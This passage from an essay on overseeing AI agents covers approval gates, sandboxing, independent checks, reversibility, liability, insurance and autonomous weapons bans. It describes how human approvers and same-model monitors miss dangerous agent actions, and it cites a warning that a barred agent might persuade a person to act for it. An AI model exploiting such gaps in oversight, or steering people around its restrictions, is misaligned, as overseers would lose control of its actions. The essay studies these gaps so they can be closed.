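*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways to reduce the number of approval requests. An agent can work without approvals inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can affect. Sandboxing cut Claude Code's requests by 84 per cent, but a sandbox protects only as well as it is configured. A person can also approve a plan instead of each step. People seem to engage more with plans, since Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of them. However, many of those rejections may reflect a preference for a different design, and a reviewer could not tell from a sensible plan to "send the drawing to Martin" which Martin the agent meant.

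### A second, independent check

A separate reviewer could catch what the first approver misses. In Anthropic's test, the automated check and the testers together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, only six more than the check alone. This strongly supports automating the review of coding commands, but 110 dangerous commands would still have passed both.

The two reviewers also need different evidence. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checker can share the agent's blind spots if it uses the same model, context and information. A second model that reads the same address book might well approve the same Martin. A much simpler program that compares the address with the hotel's list of permitted recipients would be a more independent check.

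An automated reviewer can't be accountable to the hotel either, so its maker or the company that chose it has to be. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is sensible if the reviewer knows the system well and has time to check the change. Otherwise, it returns the most dangerous decisions to the kind of approval that did worst in Anthropic's own test.

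### Who answers for the gate?

Shi and DiFranzo describe a reduced-supervision paradox, in which an agent becomes more useful as people watch it less, but accountability then depends more on the software and procedures that replace their attention. They examined 63 public sources about agents, mostly research papers. Of these, 40 made clear which tools an agent could use, and 37 made clear what records there were of its activity. Only six made clear where a person or policy could stop an action before it took effect, four described an independent check, and two described how to recover. One person did most of the classification, and a company may have safeguards it doesn't publish, but an outsider would still usually find it easier to learn what an agent did than who could have stopped it.

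Shi and DiFranzo recommend requiring stronger evidence and more independent review for actions that are harder to repair. They also want the check to happen before the harm, because an approval request that appears after the payment has gone out "records consent too late".

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, go further by moving much of the human's work to before the agent starts. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week its refusals fall disproportionately on students who need supervision. Someone who approved each refusal separately might never notice the pattern.

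The research leader should therefore set out in advance what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards she should inspect the pattern of its decisions and revise those instructions. Approval gates remain as one part of this plan.

Baum and colleagues argue for "strict moral answerability", under which the person who set the agent's terms owes an explanation for harm that falls within their role, even if they did nothing wrong. That person had an earlier chance to take precautions, so they can explain which ones they took and why. Blame is appropriate only if the explanation fails. If the software didn't follow reasonable instructions, its provider owes an explanation too, and neither party's duty reduces the other's.

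Written instructions and regular inspections could become another formality. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this "illusion of control" and say that their framework can help expose it but can't prevent it. They also limit their account to a single human principal, so it doesn't explain how a company such as Uber should divide the duty among its managers.

The furniture maker could test whether its approval gate works by occasionally inserting a fake request to send a confidential file to a stranger and recording how often the manager refuses. If the manager misses most of the fakes, the gate doesn't work, and the company could show fewer requests, display the address more clearly or block such emails altogether. If it changed nothing and a real drawing leaked, the director could hardly excuse the leak to the hotel by saying that a human had approved the email. But if the manager normally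 caught the fakes, and approved the real email on a quiet morning with a clear warning on the screen, the manager would bear some of the responsibility too.

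## Is reversibility or accountability enough without the other?

Requiring actions to be either reversible or accountable takes far fewer approval gates than requiring both, but it is safe only if one safeguard can make up for the lack of the other. The following cases cover the four combinations.

| | Someone answers for it | Nobody answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The furniture maker's agent lowers the price of a chair on the company's website | An agent that nobody can trace marks a restaurant "permanently closed" on a public map |
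| Irreversible | The company's automatic saw cuts up a customer's walnut plank, from a tree her grandfather planted | An unmarked drone selects and kills a man at a roadside, and nobody can tell who launched it |

The weaker rule permits everything here except the killing. The stronger rule permits only the price change.

### Who pays for the undo?

The map company can restore the restaurant's listing in a minute, but first someone has to report the mistake. If the agent changes the listing on Friday evening, the owner may blame the empty tables on the weather and not check the map until Monday. The owner can't edit the map, so they must also convince the map company that the restaurant is open. By then the restaurant has lost, say, £3,000 in takings that correcting the listing won't recover.

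If the agent belonged to a company that the owner could find, the owner could ask that company for the £3,000, but compensation always needs someone to pay it. An action also counts as reversible only if its cost is accepted, and the owner never accepted this cost. So unless a public fund pays, an action that nobody answers for is reversible only if the earlier state can be restored without anyone losing money. An edit to an unused draft might meet that condition, but a false listing meets it only if someone notices it before dinner.

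Suppose an agent that nobody can trace wrongly marks 3,000 restaurants as closed overnight. If each owner spends 20 minutes getting the listing corrected, the repairs take 1,000 hours, even though each change was easy to reverse. The agent can also do the same thing again the next day.

### Small changes that add up

The price change looks safe under both rules, but suppose the agent cuts the price of a £200 chair by 1 per cent every day to keep up with a rival. After 60 days the chair costs £109. Anyone at the company can undo the cuts by typing in £200, but the company can't bill the customers who paid less for the difference, and its regulars may now think £109 is the proper price.

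Checking each price cut separately would have allowed all 60. A limit on the total change works better. If the agent had been required to stop before the price fell more than 5 per cent below the last price a person approved, it would have stopped after the fifth cut.

Undoing a change can itself cause damage. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 language models real documents from 52 fields and paired every edit with an instruction to reverse it. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type, then merge them back into one file in date order. The model reversed each edit in a new session, without seeing the original. A perfect model would have reproduced the original every time.

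GPT 5.4's documents scored 94.3 out of 100 for similarity to the originals after one edit and its reversal, and 71.5 after ten such pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best after ten pairs, with 80.9, while the average model had lost about half of the content. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved. Laban and colleagues also gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, but the tools didn't help.

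Newer models may well do better, and a saved copy would have restored any of these ledgers exactly. The main lesson is that an edit shouldn't be counted as reversible just because the agent can be told to change it back.

### Does an easy undo make people careless?

Suppose the purchasing manager spends £2 of working time checking each order, which prevents a 4 per cent chance of a £120 mistake. Without the check, mistakes would cost an average of £4.80 per order, so checking is worthwhile. If the supplier then offers a right of return that cuts the cost of a mistake to £20, the average falls to 80p and the manager stops checking.

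As with the warped oak, that is sensible only if someone usually notices the mistake in time. Here, they would have to do so in at least 70 per cent of cases, and a manager who thinks "we can always send it back" may not know that figure.

The manager may also skip the check because somebody else bears part of the cost of a mistake. If each return costs the supplier another £60, a mistake costs the two companies £80 between them, or £3.20 on average per order. The check would then be worth its £2, but the furniture maker bears only 80p of that average cost. This argument is based on incentives, not on measurements of how people treat agents with an undo button, but it suggests that whoever relies on the undo should pay the full cost of using it.

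### What accountability can't replace

The customer with the walnut plank knows whom to blame, and the furniture maker may apologise and pay at once, but she still doesn't have the plank. If a court would value it at £400, the price of similar timber, the company also has a financial reason to take only £400 worth of care over it, even though she might not have sold it for £10,000.

Accountability is a much weaker substitute for reversibility when someone dies. Human Rights Watch (2024) gives three purposes for accountability: deterring future unlawful acts, punishing past ones and recognising victims' suffering. Of these, only deterrence can save a life, and only if it works before the harm occurs.

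Deterrence depends on what the responsible firm expects to pay. Suppose an AI agent has a 1 per cent chance of causing £10 million of harm, and a precaution costing £50,000 would remove the risk. The average harm is £100,000, so the precaution is worth buying. Whether a firm buys it for financial reasons depends on how much the precaution saves the firm:

saving = chance of harm × chance of being identified × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets

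| Firm | What the precaution saves it | Buys it for £50,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, certain to be identified | £100,000 | Yes |
| Has £1 million, certain to be identified | £10,000 | No |
| Can pay in full, 40% chance of being identified | £40,000 | No |
| Has £1 million, 40% chance of being identified | £4,000 | No |

For the precaution to pay for itself, a firm that is certain to be identified needs more than £5 million in assets, and a firm with ample assets needs to expect identification more than half the time. Real firms have other reasons to be careful, including their reputation and their managers' consciences, but these are weakest for a firm that nobody has heard of or can trace.

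A court could correct for catching only 40 per cent of firms by making those it catches pay two and a half times the harm. The solvent firm would then expect to pay £100,000 again. The firm with £1 million would expect to pay no more than before, because it couldn't pay even the original £10 million.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that holding the human principal accountable deters nothing when preventing the harm was not feasible. It suggests that the law may eventually have to require capable agents to operate through registered limited-liability companies (A-corps) rather than anonymously.

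But a principal who can't make an agent safer can still decide not to run it. If the agent earns £60,000 and causes £100,000 of harm on average, full liability gives its principal a good reason to switch it off. Limited liability could remove that reason, because an A-corp with £1 million in assets would expect to pay only £10,000 unless its owners were liable too. *How to Count AIs* relies on existing legal doctrines to hold owners liable in many cases where a human could have prevented the harm, and acknowledges that more may prove necessary.

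### Can compulsory insurance fix this?

The law can require the firm with £1 million to insure against harm it couldn't pay for. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that this works well if insurers can see how careful their customers are, but can backfire if they can't.

Suppose the firm must buy £10 million of cover at a premium equal to the insurer's average payout. If the insurer can check whether the firm has taken the precaution, it charges £100,000 without it and almost nothing with it, so the firm spends £50,000 on the precaution to save nearly £100,000. If the insurer can't check, it charges the same either way, and the precaution saves the firm nothing. Without insurance, it would have saved the firm £10,000.

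Insurance doesn't solve the problem of identification either. If victims can trace the firm only 40 per cent of the time, the insurer pays only 40 per cent of the time. The insurer can then charge £40,000 to a firm that skips the precaution, and the firm still won't spend £50,000 on the precaution to avoid that premium. The law would have to make agents traceable as well.

Shavell also points out that some people can't afford the premium even though their activity does more good than harm. A start-up that will earn £300,000 next year but has £60,000 in the bank today might have to close. Requiring firms to hold minimum assets would also exclude it, but wouldn't weaken the remaining firms' incentives.

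There is good evidence from an older industry, oil and gas drilling, that compulsory insurance can reduce harm. A 2001 Texas law made drillers insure against damage beyond their own assets. According to the American Economic Association, insurers set premiums partly by each firm's safety record. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that the requirement substantially improved environmental outcomes among small firms and reduced their production. Most of that production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, so some of the benefit may have come from changing who drilled rather than making each driller more careful.

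Insurers of AI agents have no comparable records. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked US state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and that regulators approved more than 80 per cent of the requests. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policy interventions to help build a market. Some insurers have begun to sell policies specifically for AI. But if the law required £10 million of cover that nobody would sell, it would in effect ban the agent.

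Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues for a narrow insurance mandate. It would cover catastrophes caused by a few major AI developers, preferably through one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. A developer couldn't meet the requirement just by setting up its own insurer. A company loses sales when its product hurts customers who can judge its safety, but it loses far fewer when a catastrophe hits outsiders, so an insurer has more to correct in that case.

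A specialised insurer could also pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone, as American car insurers do by jointly funding an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although the company didn't fund Trout's research. The proposal wouldn't cover deliberate misuse, because nobody can buy insurance against their own intentional attacks.

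Even where insurance works, as *Acting with AI* (2026) notes, it determines who pays, not who is responsible and why.

### When waiting is irreversible too

Strictly requiring a system to ask a person before doing anything irreversible would make some systems more dangerous, even though reversibility and accountability can each fail alone. Suppose a self-driving car sees a child run into the road. Braking hard might injure the driver behind, and nobody could undo that injury, so the car would have to ask first. If the person takes two seconds to answer, a car going 30 miles an hour will travel about 27 metres before it starts braking.

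Some medical devices can't wait either. A fully automatic defibrillator checks a patient's heart rhythm and, if a shock could help, delivers it without anyone pressing a button. Both the shock and the death it might prevent are irreversible. The weaker rule gives the right result here because it lets the device act as long as its maker or the hospital answers for it.

Waiting has option value only if someone can learn something useful before it is too late. A better version of the stronger rule would therefore require comparing the irreversible effects of acting with those of waiting. People would have to make most of that comparison beforehand, by measuring how often the car brakes for a plastic bag and how often it misses a child. They should also specify which emergencies qualify. Otherwise an agent might treat an expiring discount as an emergency, even though the company would lose only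 the discount.

Many worthwhile actions that are less urgent can't be undone either. Suppose the furniture maker's agent discovers at midnight on Friday that its motorised beds can fold up with people inside. It could email all 4,000 owners at once and tell them not to use the beds. The company would lose sales if the agent were wrong, and could never fully withdraw the warning. But if the agent waited until Monday for approval, another customer might break a wrist. A director could resolve this by approving the wording in advance and specifying which test results justify sending it.

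The stronger rule also stops the agent from thanking a supplier by email, because an email can't be unsent. An unwanted thank-you note does little harm, so the company needs some measure of severity as well as reversibility.

### Should some uses be banned?

Neither form of the rule lets the unmarked drone act alone. People disagree about whether an approval gate is enough for such a weapon, whether limits on the weapon could replace the gate, and whether a machine that did better than soldiers should be allowed to act alone.

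Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) calls for a treaty banning weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants to ban weapons that target people, along with those whose effects their users can't predict. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the UN Secretary-General has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". In OpenAI's white paper, Shavit and colleagues said only that it might be prudent to keep AI agents from controlling weapons. They also warned that an agent barred from an action might persuade a person to take it instead, so restricting the agent's own tools may not be enough.

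The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* proposes banning some autonomous weapons and limiting the others' targets, as well as where, for how long and on what scale they could operate. This is close to permitting the second group under a severity limit. Some weapons already work within narrow limits, such as Israel's Iron Dome and the US Phalanx system, which shoot down incoming missiles and might fire too late if they waited for approval.

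A severity limit works only if someone can predict the worst the system might do. Predictability is the main factual difference between the weapons the ICRC would limit and the unpredictable ones it would ban. In software, a £50 spending cap limits what an anonymous shopping agent can lose, but no similar figure limits the damage from a leaked secret.

Others would give more weight to performance. Simpson and Müller would accept harms from AI that are no one's fault if the AI made everyone affected safer and failed as rarely as possible. Santos (2015), in *Autonomous and unaccountable*, preferred regulation to a ban, partly because autonomous weapons might one day become better at sparing civilians. Santos would hold the person who ordered the weapon's use responsible. The man's family could then hold someone to account, but only if they could find out who gave the order, and Santos doubted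 that military secrecy would allow that.

Supporters of a ban and those who would judge these weapons by their performance disagree about whether machines will ever judge people's behaviour as well as people do. Human Rights Watch thinks this unlikely, because a machine can't relate to someone as a fellow human being and may misread their fear as a threat. Its broader claim that these systems lack complex reasoning is less convincing than it once was, but reasoning well about a written problem isn't evidence that a drone can recognise surrender through smoke. The ICRC adds that the most technologically advanced wars have brought civilians widespread devastation, not better protection. This is a fair reason to doubt manufacturers' promises, but it doesn't show whether civilians would have fared better in the same wars with older weapons.

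Even with better evidence, Human Rights Watch would still object that a machine that reduces people to data violates their dignity, and Sparrow would want someone to be responsible for each death. Simpson and Müller, however, could accept a death for which nobody was to blame.

Governments haven't settled the question either. On 21 November 2026, members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A majority of participating governments argued that the laws of war weren't designed for automated targeting. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons. Because the convention works by consensus, the opponents could block a mandate. A group of experts will instead draft a text in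 2027 and 2028, before states decide whether it should be binding.
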